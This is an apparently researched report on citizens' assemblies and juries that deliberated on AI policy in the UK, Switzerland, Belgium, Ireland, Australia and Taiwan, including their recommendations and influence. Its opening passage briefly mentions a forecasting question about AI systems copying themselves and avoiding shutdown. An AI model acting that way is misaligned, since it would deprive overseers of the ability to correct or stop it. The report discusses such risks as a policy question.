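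The sceptics and the worried group started from different pictures of the world. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out when a more intelligent species arrived. Misunderstanding does not explain the gap between them, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. One of the best test questions was whether independent evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

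The same is true outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done joint research with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent said someone had, 24 per cent said no one had, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

Organisers should therefore not expect a lay panel to settle the probability after hearing both camps for a few days. If nearly all members end up close to one figure, organisers should suspect that one camp had better speakers or that members wanted to agree. A report that shows the spread of members' estimates would be more honest. Organisers can also explain the kind of uncertainty involved. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling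 a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six, but a single number would not show that range.

The failure to converge matters less for deciding what risk is acceptable. One participant in the debate saw no reason for policy to differ between a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die, because both were far too high. So people who disagree about the odds may support the same precautions. But the sceptics' median estimate was about an eighth of 1 per cent, and someone who believes that figure may well accept a training run that someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent would forbid.

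The two camps also agreed more about evidence than about theory. Sceptics who found the abstract arguments unconvincing would have become more worried if a real system had shown dangerous abilities. An assembly could therefore decide what should happen if testers find a particular ability. Members who disagree about the odds can still agree on such a rule.

### Secrecy, speed and dangerous information

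Some of the evidence about frontier AI is confidential, and some is an information hazard, meaning that spreading it could help someone do harm. To decide how strictly to control a model that can supply instructions for making a pathogen, a panel needs to know how much help the model gives, but not the instructions themselves. It may have to take the word of the company or a government laboratory on this. Security vetting would let members see more, but it would exclude anyone who failed or refused the checks, so the panel would no longer be chosen purely by lottery. A vetted panel also could not publish its full reasons, and Fishkin thinks publishing them is what allows other citizens to follow a panel without doing so blindly.

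Governments can also act much faster than assemblies. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two days earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had closed its survey on possible government restrictions. An assembly of average length would have needed most of a year to consider such an order.

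Citizens could instead set limits on emergency powers before anyone needs them, but they cannot foresee every kind of emergency. An assembly held in 2025 might have discussed shutting a model down without thinking of a ban based on nationality. Assemblies would do better to focus on limits that suit any emergency, such as how soon an order expires, who must renew it and what officials must publish afterwards. Some proposals would go further and give citizens direct power over AI laboratories.

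A citizens' panel that reviews conduct after an incident does not have to decide quickly, and trial jurors already make similar judgments when they decide whether a defendant took reasonable care. But panel members would know how events turned out, which makes almost any earlier warning look obvious. They would also need specialists to explain what went wrong and someone with the legal power to obtain internal documents. If the panel is reviewing the government's own response, parliament or a court should commission it, because a ministry choosing witnesses for an inquiry into itself is unlikely to choose its harshest critics.

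## Citizens' juries and panels on AI in the United Kingdom

British organisations have put questions about AI to citizens' juries since 2018. Most of these juries considered everyday uses, such as software that shortlists job applicants. The People's Panel on AI got more attention because it met during the first international summit on frontier AI, in 2023. Two less famous juries in 2019 had the clearest effect on official policy. Their commissioner was already writing guidance and needed their conclusions for it.

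The RSA's juries, which DeepMind helped to fund, covered criminal justice, healthcare and recruitment. The RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* reports that participants who discussed police stop-and-search wanted some human oversight of every AI decision and a system of accountability. On healthcare, participants worried that AI would lack the emotional depth to treat a patient as a whole person. The RSA addressed its findings to companies and public bodies in general, rather than to a single authority with a decision to make. The RSA's work had its most traceable effect on the 2019 juries, whose organisers used a question from an RSA survey to pick jurors with a typical range of views on automation.

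### Accuracy or explanation

In April 2018 the government asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to work with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, on guidance for explaining AI decisions. To inform this guidance, the 2019 juries in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members, weighed the accuracy of AI decisions against having them explained.

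*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers of two citizens' juries advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website, and paid each of them £500 for five days. They chose 36 of the 451 applicants to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. One witness argued for accuracy, another argued for explanation, and two more covered the trade-off and the law. Jurors then chose between three imaginary systems in four situations. The votes below combine both juries.

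| System | Diagnosing strokes | Matching kidneys to patients | Shortlisting job applicants | Choosing offenders for rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

For strokes, system A would get 25 cases in 100 wrong and system C only five. Jurors thought an explanation could wait until after treatment. One group in Coventry said a kidney match was like winning the lottery, in that nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. A rejected job applicant, however, could use an explanation to do better next time or to challenge an unfair decision. In the criminal justice case, jurors doubted that software should do such a complicated job without human involvement.

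No juror thought organisations should explain AI decisions in every context. Doctors appear to feel differently. In a survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. The juries are more useful to a regulator because the jurors were asked how much accuracy they would give up for explanations, and the physicians were not.

The contrast in the votes between healthcare and the other fields is less reliable than it looks. On healthcare, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. On recruitment and criminal justice, they heard from professionals who might use the systems, but not from job applicants or offenders. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between all three systems. Most of the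 jurors were recruited through a job website, so some may already have been thinking about automated shortlisting.

Some experts reject the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because there are ways to explain even very accurate systems. The ICO acknowledged this objection but said it had simplified the matter to give jurors a clear choice. As a result, jurors could not vote to require developers to provide both.

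The ICO and the Turing published their guidance in May 2020, according to the ICO's *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*. The guidance lists five "contextual factors" that affect why people want an explanation: the field in which the decision is made, its impact, the data used, the urgency and the audience. The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* credits them to the regulator's own research, "particularly with members of the public". The passage on these factors follows from what jurors concluded, so the juries did influence the guidance, though they were not the only influence. The point about audience seems to owe more to the ICO's discussions with industry, where participants argued that a doctor may need an explanation more than the patient does.

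The guidance is advice on good practice, so the jurors changed the regulator's recommendations but not the law. It may change, because the ICO has had it under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, according to a notice on the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*. Regulations that took effect in May 2026 also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). If the ICO keeps the jurors' distinctions in that code, they would carry more weight than they do in voluntary guidance.

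The Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research organisation, addressed a more contentious technology through its Citizens' Biometrics Council. In 2020, about 50 members of the public discussed facial recognition and other ways of identifying people from physical traits. They wanted stronger legislation and an independent body to oversee the technology. The institute could publish and lobby for these recommendations, but unlike the ICO, it had no rules of its own to change.

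### A panel beside the Bletchley summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments, AI companies, academics and some civil society groups discussed frontier AI. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, thought the guest list favoured a few companies and governments. With the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, it organised an open letter of protest that had over 100 signatories. According to its *Annual Report 2023–24*, the group also set up the People's Panel on AI to draw attention to the lack of public input.

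Its research director, Tim Davies, criticised the preparations in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*. The government's summary of its consultations before the summit reported worries that public "scepticism and fears" were holding back the adoption of AI. But Davies (2023) wrote that officials had held few if any direct discussions with the public about those fears, and that they seemed to think the answer might be a publicity campaign.

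The panel's members attended the AI Fringe, a separate week of public events in London, rather than the summit itself. Milltown Partners, a consultancy, ran the Fringe with partners from industry, universities and civil society. The Fringe was meant to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI, so the panel heard a good deal about jobs, schools and creative work. Its members followed the summit mainly through recordings and published documents.

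Connected by Data had six weeks to organise the panel, much less than usual. The Sortition Foundation saved time by contacting people on an opt-in list instead of sending letters to random addresses. More than 490 people expressed interest. According to Davies in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023), the foundation picked 12 people at random within categories, with an even gender split, ages from 22 to 70, and a mix of rural and urban areas. It also balanced the panel by experience of AI, from people who felt able to explain it to people who had never thought about it.

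This last category guarded against a panel made up only of people already comfortable with AI. It could not correct for recruiting from a list of people who had signed up to hear about citizens' panels, who are probably more interested in public affairs than their neighbours. All the panel members also came from England, although the government hosting the summit represented the whole United Kingdom.

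Twelve people joined the panel's first video call on 25 October, and eleven presented the recommendations on 3 November. The one departure cut the panel by a twelfth and left an odd number of members, so it could not be split evenly by gender.

### Four days in London

On the first day, panel members talked about AI they already knew, such as smart speakers and social media feeds. They then heard Nick Clegg of Meta speak at the British Library. They also discussed the day with Abeba Birhane, a researcher advising the Mozilla Foundation, which helped fund the panel.

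On Wednesday the participants tried ChatGPT and questioned scientists who were using AI in their work. At a Fringe session on public involvement, they asked whether the discussion should start with what is good for society instead of with the technology. On Thursday they watched the summit's working groups report back, then questioned four experts, including an official from the government department responsible for AI. They wrote their recommendations on Friday morning and presented them that afternoon to an audience that included people from Google, Mozilla and the trade association techUK.

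Members arrived mostly afraid of AI, and several left more hopeful. Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, attribute the change to seeing what the software could not do, which made AI seem more like a tool and less like magic. For instance, ChatGPT's answer to the panel was that Boris Johnson had been prime minister when its knowledge ended in January 2022. He had left office more than a year before the session.

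The limits of AI in 2023 were a fragile reason for hope. Developers soon gave chatbots access to current information, and by late 2026 AI systems could do many things that a panel in 2023 might reasonably have thought they couldn't. A briefing that reassures people by showing them AI's current limits should also cover how quickly earlier limits disappeared. There was also no control group, so the organisers' impressions are the main evidence that views changed at all.

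### The seven recommendations

The panel's recommendations, which Davies (2023) published in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, were:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, and includes the global south.
2. A system of AI governance in the UK in which the government and citizens take decisions together, on evidence from researchers, industry and civil society.
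3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI at school, at home, at work and in the community, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
4. Training to help people work alongside AI, perhaps paid for from a fund to which employers contribute.
5. A continuing national conversation about AI, with the People's Panel kept in being.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
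7. Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that would protect companies' intellectual property but could be opened when something goes wrong.

The global body is the most ambitious of these proposals, but the panel did not say what the body could forbid or how it would deal with a government that ignored it. The panel had a single morning for drafting, which was hardly enough time to work that out. The flight recorder is a more modest proposal and easier to put into practice. A regulator could require one, and the comparison with aircraft makes clear who would open it and when.

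The second and fifth recommendations ask for more public participation, which Connected by Data also campaigns for. The organisers had asked the panel to imagine how people might take part in future decisions about AI, so it was almost certain to recommend something like this. Members may well have believed in it strongly, since most of them volunteered to carry on afterwards, but the recommendations would have been stronger evidence that citizens want more say if the panel had raised the idea unprompted.

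According to the AI Fringe's report on the week, members wanted binding law with penalties and asked why Britain was not developing rules as strong as the European Union's. One member asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" None of the seven recommendations mentions penalties, so a minister who read only those would have missed the demand that was most awkward for the government's policy at the time of avoiding new legislation on AI.

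The panel also took extreme risks seriously but did not put them first. It was glad that the summit's declaration acknowledged the importance of AI safety, and wanted to hear more about practical systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. It wanted to hear more, too, about climate change, the power of technologists and the harm AI already does through social media.

### What came of the panel

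TechUK gave the warmest response. Its deputy chief executive promised to think hard about what the recommendations meant for policy, and in December two panel members, Janet and Sharif, opened techUK's annual conference on digital ethics. Janet also spoke at a school's conference in Cornwall. The panel continued to meet monthly by video, and by February 2024 Connected by Data was looking for sponsors to keep it going, according to its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024).

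No official guidance, rule or programme is known to have changed as a result of the panel. Connected by Data's annual report lists talks and events as the panel's impact. It claims policy successes for some of the group's other campaigns, so it would presumably have mentioned any that came from the panel. The foreword to *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* welcomes the government's later response on AI regulation for covering some of the issues raised during the week, such as bias, privacy and skills. The panel can take little credit for their inclusion, because almost everyone working on AI policy was raising them.

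One passage in the government's summaries of the summit, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), resembles the panel's second recommendation. In it, a round table chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University urged governments to include a wide cross-section of citizens, for example on advisory boards. But the government published the summaries on 1 November, two days before the panel presented anything, and stated that they were not UK policy.

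Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* (2024) suggests that a short panel tied to an event may make the public "voices and perspectives" rather than decision-makers, and the organisation did not expect the panel to take decisions. The description is fair, and it suggests that anyone who copies the format should check whether the decision-makers at the event have agreed beforehand to listen. The techUK audience had come to hear the panel, but the ministers at Bletchley had not committed to listening to it.

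The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation, although it had also supported the panel and sat on its advisory group. On the Thursday, the evaluator called the project "highly ambitious" and praised the team's flexibility (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4*, 2023). The panel had not yet written its recommendations, so the praise concerns how the week was going rather than what it produced.

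The project's most useful lesson is its speed. Henrietta Hopkins, whose firm ran the discussions, had worried that six weeks was too short for proper deliberation. She concluded that the project had not compromised any principles and began trying "lightning deliberation" in other work. Four days is about the average length of a citizens' jury, so most of the time was saved in preparation. The pace was still hard on the members. Janet described the week as exhausting and recalled people waking at three in the morning to write down questions. A panel organised this fast can at least comment on a summit while journalists and officials are still paying attention.

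The panel is a poorer guide to what the public would think. The AI Fringe's report acknowledges that no one group can speak for the entire public and that the members did not agree on every point. The published recommendations don't include vote counts, so readers can't tell whether all eleven members wanted a global governing body or six did and the others went along.

### Residents who question developers

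Greater Manchester's People's Panel for AI, run from Manchester Metropolitan University, lets trained residents question businesses and researchers about technology they are developing. In the panel's terms of reference, Manchester Metropolitan University (2023) describes it as a "sounding board" for new products and research and a way to give people confidence in questioning how others use technology. The panel does not have one set question to answer or a final report to write.

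The organisers of the Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI recruit through community roadshows instead of drawing a sample by lot, so the panel is not a mini-public. In 2024 they held five roadshows in north Manchester, in Moston, Cheetham Hill, Harpurhey and Newton Heath (Kaleem, 2024, *Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI continues to inspire and grow*). The recruits then received training in AI. Recruiting in people's own neighbourhoods can reach residents who would ignore a letter from a university, but it gives no grounds for treating the panel's views as representative of Greater Manchester.

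Whether a panel represents the wider public matters less when its task is to question a developer. One resident who points out that an app is useless to someone without a smartphone has told the company something it needs to know, even if most of the city would disagree. The company also hears the criticism while it can still change the product. However, developers may treat a friendly session as proof of public approval, even though residents have commented only on the products that companies chose to bring.

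Manchester City Council became the panel's first official "adopter" in 2024, and the panel has helped it consider how to use AI in its services. This is a change in an official programme, since the council now has a regular way to hear from residents before it introduces AI. It would be stronger evidence of influence if the council published which systems it altered or dropped after a session. (Some police forces use ethics committees in a similar way.)

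### Experts, advisers and a call for a permanent assembly

National government has so far found it easier to consult experts than citizens. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs many of the state's online services, held the first meeting of a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. Its members are independent experts from civil society, universities, industry and the public sector, according to the minutes published by GDS (2026). The Bletchley round table had wanted ordinary citizens to sit on this sort of board.

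Lay people have had more success in advising researchers. Connected by Data convened another group, the People's Advisory Panel, for Public Voices in AI, a publicly funded research project. According to the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*, the researchers took the panel's advice and commissioned a young working-class artist to present their findings as an online comic. The panel had a traceable effect on how the researchers communicated their work, but it did not change government policy. Its members wanted more influence than that. In an article written ahead of a government spending review and introduced on Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* page, they complained that under a quarter of the population felt that decisions about AI reflected their views and values.

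The University of Edinburgh has since called on the UK government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with permanent funding and members chosen by random sampling. Its *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* supports the proposal with a 2025 survey in which 60 per cent of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

The proposal for a permanent citizens' body came from the Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Despite the headline, this was not a citizens' assembly. It is useful to know that people who work with AI, including officials and financiers, would accept such a body, but this is not evidence that a representative group of citizens would ask for one after weighing the cost.

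The participants also wanted a legal requirement that private companies show a public benefit before using Scottish health data. A citizens' jury might easily have suggested the same. Another of their proposals was long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the University of Edinburgh hosts. A randomly chosen panel might have agreed that the machine was worth the money, but it would probably have asked what else the money could buy.

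## What citizens' assemblies in other countries concluded

Citizens' panels in Switzerland, Belgium, Ireland and Australia mostly accepted AI, provided that people stay in control of it and public authorities supervise it. The Swiss and Belgian panels considered AI as a whole, and neither asked for its development to be slowed, although many people say in polls that they fear where it is heading. EPFL's 2025 assembly in Lausanne offers the best chance to see how deliberation affects that fear, because the organisers surveyed the public first and then let members choose their own issues.

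### From worries to proposals in Switzerland

The 734 people who answered EPFL's questionnaire were not hostile to AI. Most (63 per cent) agreed that it makes life simpler, and slightly more people felt positive about its effect on society than felt negative. But 70 per cent wanted public authorities to control its development strictly, and 90 per cent thought an AI system should always tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Half had little or no trust in technology companies such as Google and OpenAI to develop AI responsibly, while 57 per cent had high trust in universities. (A university had sent the questionnaire, which may have flattered that last figure.)

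The questionnaire also asked how concerned people were about six possible problems. The table shows their answers next to the closest proposal the assembly later made.

| Problem | Very or extremely concerned | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious uses | 81% | Federal task force on cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | Label for work made by humans |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Courses on data protection |
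| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | None |
| Job losses | 59% | Levy on AI providers, help with retraining |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | Independent body to audit ethical compliance |

Members organised their proposals around five issues and addressed some to society and others to policymakers. The EPFL AI Center counts 20, though the English version of its report has only 19 numbered proposals.

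Members wanted a national AI strategy and a new federal office to carry it out. Politicians, experts and citizens would jointly check the strategy's progress, possibly through further citizens' assemblies.

On access and education, participants wanted schools, libraries and the media to teach people about AI and help those who become dependent on it. They also asked for more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people would keep meeting in person.

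For workers, members proposed retraining, changes to unemployment insurance, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The levy would be hard to collect because an employer who cuts staff after buying software usually has several reasons.

Members proposed an official label for human creations, perhaps backed by a digital signature, to help people tell human work from AI output. A signature can show who issued a file but not whether that person used AI to make it, so the label would still depend on trust or inspections. Members also wanted to let authors refuse AI use of their work. They proposed the cybercrime task force, the courses and the audit body under the fifth issue, responsible practice.

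The worry about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable appears only in the report's preamble. Members objected to AI making decisions in their place and called for limits on how far AI systems can decide things autonomously, a view the preamble summarises as "AI, good servant, bad master". A government could write such limits into law, for example by banning fully automated decisions about benefits or by requiring that operators can always shut a system down. But members did not say which decisions they had in mind. The preamble also carries less weight than the proposals, because it summarises remarks members made at the end, whereas they approved the proposals word for word.

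Some of the proposals could help indirectly, since a federal AI office might monitor dangerous models and an audit body might test them. However, members described the office's job as carrying out a strategy that respects human rights and Swiss values, and the auditors' job as checking good practice. They did not ask either body to test for dangerous abilities or to stop a model's release.

The 63 per cent figure covers the survey's respondents, not the 40 members. "Too powerful or uncontrollable" could also describe either a system that escapes its developers or an algorithm that already has too much influence over what people read. Even so, the worry was more common than worry about jobs, which got an issue of its own.

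### Belgium's nine messages

Belgium's panel met during the country's EU presidency, over three weekends between February and April 2024. Its 60 members considered how AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what European governments and companies should concentrate on over the next five years. Their answers, nine "key messages", appear in the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).

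Members were surprised to learn that the EU's new AI Act treated deepfakes as low risk, and they wanted the EU to reclassify them as high risk. They suggested financial penalties for suppliers whose AI brings society too little benefit for the resources it consumes. They also wanted the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw systems that break its rules. On the economy, they criticised the power of a few mostly foreign companies and raised the idea of a universal basic income, but they admitted that they had not reached a developed view and asked for a separate citizens' panel on the subject.

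Members wanted a human involved throughout any important decision that uses AI, such as a diagnosis or a loan, not just at the end. They were more permissive about war. They wanted humans to keep ultimate responsibility but could accept a decision by a machine if people controlled the data behind it, and they thought AI might make attacks more precise.

The message on global agreements came closest to addressing extreme risk. Members pointed out that countries had made agreements on nuclear weapons and landmines but not on AI, and they wanted the EU to take the lead. The agreements they wanted would cover ethics (including the use of AI in armed conflict), climate impact and social justice, but not the danger of losing control of AI. They also noted that such agreements might slow development in Europe to the advantage of other powers, so they wanted to balance promoting European values against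 keeping up a rapid pace.

It is disputed how far these conclusions were the members' own. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed all three weekends and report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that members chose their own themes, but that the organisers framed the discussion on the assumption that AI would go on developing, which left no room to question whether it should. The organisers also stressed that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. More than 40 experts took part, but critics of the AI Act from trade unions and digital rights groups were missing.

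The most serious doubt concerns the choice of speakers for the last weekend, which the organisers changed to "re-balance" the mood after members had been critical of AI in the early sessions. This would have been reasonable if the earlier experts had been mostly critical too, but according to Petit and Oleart they had mostly been positive, so the organisers were countering the members' own opinions.

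Those opinions changed over the course of the panel. On a scale from 1 to 5, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and their agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers presented this as proof that citizens' panels transform people, but they reported no control group, and their choice of speakers may explain part of the change.

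Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel was "citizenwashing", their term for using a citizens' panel to provide legitimacy. They found a similar pattern in a 2023 panel, in which the European Commission asked 150 people what should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds. Only one of that panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties.

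Their evidence about the framing and the speakers is strong. Their finding that the Belgian panel gave little attention to social and environmental effects in its conclusions is less convincing, because members devoted one of their nine messages to the environment. Press Club, a Brussels journalists' club, also published a press release acknowledging that EU policy did not sufficiently address members' concerns about the environment and deepfakes. The panel accepted the government's premise that Europe should develop AI, but it did not simply endorse the new law.

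### Health juries in Ireland and Australia

Assemblies given narrower questions made more precise demands. In 2024 IPPOSI, an Irish body that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, asked 24 people whether Ireland should increase its use of AI in health care. They heard experts in six online sessions, then spent a weekend near Dublin drafting recommendations (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare*).

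Jurors could "love", "like", "live with", "lament" or "loathe" each recommendation, which passed if at least 80 per cent of them chose one of the first three. Five opponents out of 24 could therefore block a recommendation. This rule favours proposals that few jurors oppose, so a demand to keep AI out of some kinds of care altogether would have had little chance of passing. The jury also produced a minority report, according to *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025) by iheed, a medical education company whose adviser was a juror.

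The 25 recommendations that passed would give the state a large role. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that jurors wanted a statutory regulator to license AI in health care, set standards and penalise breaches. A separate commissioner would handle complaints from the public. Jurors also asked for contingency plans in case AI systems fail.

TechCentral.ie's *Citizens’ jury calls for regulation in AI for healhcare* adds that the jury supported early use of low-risk tools under human supervision. It also agreed that patients' data could be used automatically to train AI, as long as people know about it and can opt out. The jury said patients should be told when AI is involved in their care and, "where feasible", be able to choose care without it. Hospitals can offer that choice only while they have staff who can do the work without AI.

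IPPOSI itself put the question to the jury, with the help of a €59,976 award listed in Research Ireland's *Creating a 'learning' health system*. No minister had commissioned the jury, so in February 2025 the jurors wrote an open letter asking the health and enterprise ministers to engage with their recommendations.

In 2023, an Australian jury of 30 considered a more open question: in which circumstances, "if any", health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. After 18 days of mostly online work, the jurors welcomed clinical uses of AI provided that strong governance was in place (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024, *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*). Since they could have answered "none", their support makes it less likely that the Irish jurors accepted AI only because IPPOSI had asked them about increasing its use.

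### A national assembly for Ireland

Irish politicians have also proposed a citizens' assembly on AI in general. It was one of 85 recommendations in a parliamentary AI committee's first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and the committee repeated it in its second report in June 2026. The committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan of Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, argued in the party's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that earlier assemblies had created "real momentum for action" on difficult issues. His reasons for holding one on AI were mainly about jobs, public services and young people's safety online.

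The two houses of the Irish parliament set up citizens' assemblies by resolution, as the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). In practice, a government with a majority can decide whether such a resolution passes, and Martin's government seems not to have taken up the proposal.

In October 2026 Martin planned a new cabinet committee on AI that he would chair (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee*, 2026). The committee would help ministers coordinate their policies, but it would not consult citizens. In November Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly, this time on the technology's trade-offs (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026). A question about trade-offs would be better than "AI policy and ethics", which is too broad for 100 people to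 settle in a few weekends.

### Where the panels agree and disagree

The table compares the four panels with the British People's Panel on AI, which met beside the Bletchley summit.

| Panel | Question | Members | Main demands | Catastrophic risk or slower development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | When, if ever, should health systems use AI to detect or diagnose disease? | 30 | Strong governance of clinical AI | Outside the question |
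| United Kingdom, 2023 | No single question; members followed the week of the summit | 11 at the end | Global governing body, training, transparency | Took extreme risks seriously, but no recommendation to slow down |
| Belgium, 2024 | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should come first over five years? | 60 | Human control, education, action on deepfakes, European investment | Wanted global agreements, but also a rapid pace in Europe |
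| Ireland, 2024 | Should Ireland use more AI in health care? | 24 | Regulator, commissioner, disclosure to patients, data opt-out | Outside the question |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Members chose the issues | 40 | Federal AI office, audit body, label for human work, support for workers | No proposal; preamble calls for limits on autonomous decisions |

The panels repeatedly called for public supervision, disclosure, human control and education. They did so despite having different briefings and questions, so a government can be fairly confident that these measures would be popular. But all five countries are wealthy democracies, and people in countries with weaker regulators or less access to AI may want different things. The demands are also easy to agree on in general terms, and the panels differed more when they went into detail.

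Belgian participants wanted labels on AI-generated images, while Swiss participants wanted a label for human-made work. The Swiss idea may be more practical, because honest artists have a reason to apply for a label, whereas people making deepfakes will avoid labelling them as AI-generated. But it would do little to help a voter judge whether an unlabelled video of a politician is real.

The panels also disagreed about health data. The Irish jury would include everyone's data in AI training unless they opted out. The Belgian panel liked the idea of pooling anonymised records across Europe, but wanted only health professionals, not companies, to see them. That condition could exclude many of the firms that develop medical AI.

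The Swiss assembly wanted AI providers to pay a tax when their AI destroys jobs. The Belgian assembly suggested taxing only the profits made from AI, to avoid holding back growing businesses. The Belgian members had heard a lot about Europe's competitive position, which may explain some of the difference.

Views on human control also differed. The Swiss participants wanted limits on autonomous decisions in general. The English jurors of 2019 mostly preferred a more accurate system for diagnosing strokes, even if its decisions could not be explained. People may well hold both views, wanting control in principle but giving some up when their health depends on speed and accuracy.

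### Why extreme risk is missing

For the health juries, silence about catastrophe means nothing. A juror deciding how hospitals should read scans had no reason to bring it up.

One of the Belgian panel's questions was about risks, so it had an opportunity to consider whether developers can control an advanced AI system. However, the organisers deliberately left out any explanation of how AI works, because they saw citizens' expertise as "social and human, not technological". Without that explanation, members would have found it hard to judge the question of control. They did reach a judgment on pace, recognising that global agreements might slow AI down and treating this as a disadvantage. Their briefings on Europe's competitors made that judgment more likely, but they had still considered slowing down.

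The EPFL assembly's choices are harder to explain, because members could choose any issue. The survey had asked people to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. About 40 per cent chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and only about 17 per cent chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers. (These percentages are calculated from the EPFL AI Center's figures, which are shares of all answers.) The assembly, however, made work one of its five issues and left out uncontrolled AI.

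Members may have become less worried as they learned more. In the exit survey they reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. If that is why they were silent, their silence was a considered judgment and governments should give it some weight.

The assembly's format could also explain its silence on losing control of AI. Speakers covered topics including how AI works, digital sovereignty, data security and regulation, but the final report does not mention a session on loss of control. Members also had to address their proposals to Swiss society or Swiss policymakers, and it is easier to think of something a canton can do about retraining workers than about a model that an American company is building. A speaker could have explained what a small country can do, such as supporting a treaty or buying only from developers who allow independent testing.

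The format is the likelier explanation. The preamble draws on what members said at the end, and after four days of discussion they were still asking for limits on autonomous AI, but nobody had turned that concern into a proposal. The British panel, which met alongside a summit on frontier AI, did comment on extreme risk, which suggests that people will discuss the subject when someone raises it.

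A future assembly could test this with little extra effort. All tables would work with an open agenda, but half would also have to say what their country should do, if anything, about AI systems that their developers cannot control.

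## Taiwan's deliberations on AI fraud and false information

Supporters of public deliberation on AI cite Taiwan more often than any other country. In March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs asked 447 citizens how large online platforms should deal with false information made with AI, and by the end of July Taiwan had a new law against online fraud. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, credits the citizens, who in Tang's telling proposed that social media companies pay scam victims' full losses. More than 85 per cent approved the package, Parliament made it law, and in 2025 investment scams using deepfakes (convincing AI imitations of real people) fell by more than 94 per cent. Tang calls the problem "all but solved". Writers abroad have repeated the story. Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*, for example, quotes Tang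 as saying that deepfake advertisements have disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Taiwan.

If this account is right, Taiwan is the clearest case anywhere of a government adopting the public's recommendations on AI policy. The law exists and changed how Meta behaved, but there is much weaker evidence that its main ideas came from the participants.

### vTaiwan and Polis

Taiwan was known for online consultation long before 2024. Around the end of 2014, a government minister asked volunteer programmers from the civic group g0v, including Tang, for a better way to discuss new laws with the public. They built vTaiwan, an open consultation that began online and ended with live-streamed meetings between officials, companies and campaigners. Its best-known case, in 2015, was about how to regulate Uber. The conclusions did not bind ministers.

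For the online stage, vTaiwan used a tool called Polis. Users write short statements, and other users vote to agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to each other, which limits quarrels. Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It compresses this table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together, and then divides the map into groups. The groups are based only on votes, so Polis does not need data on anyone's age or party.

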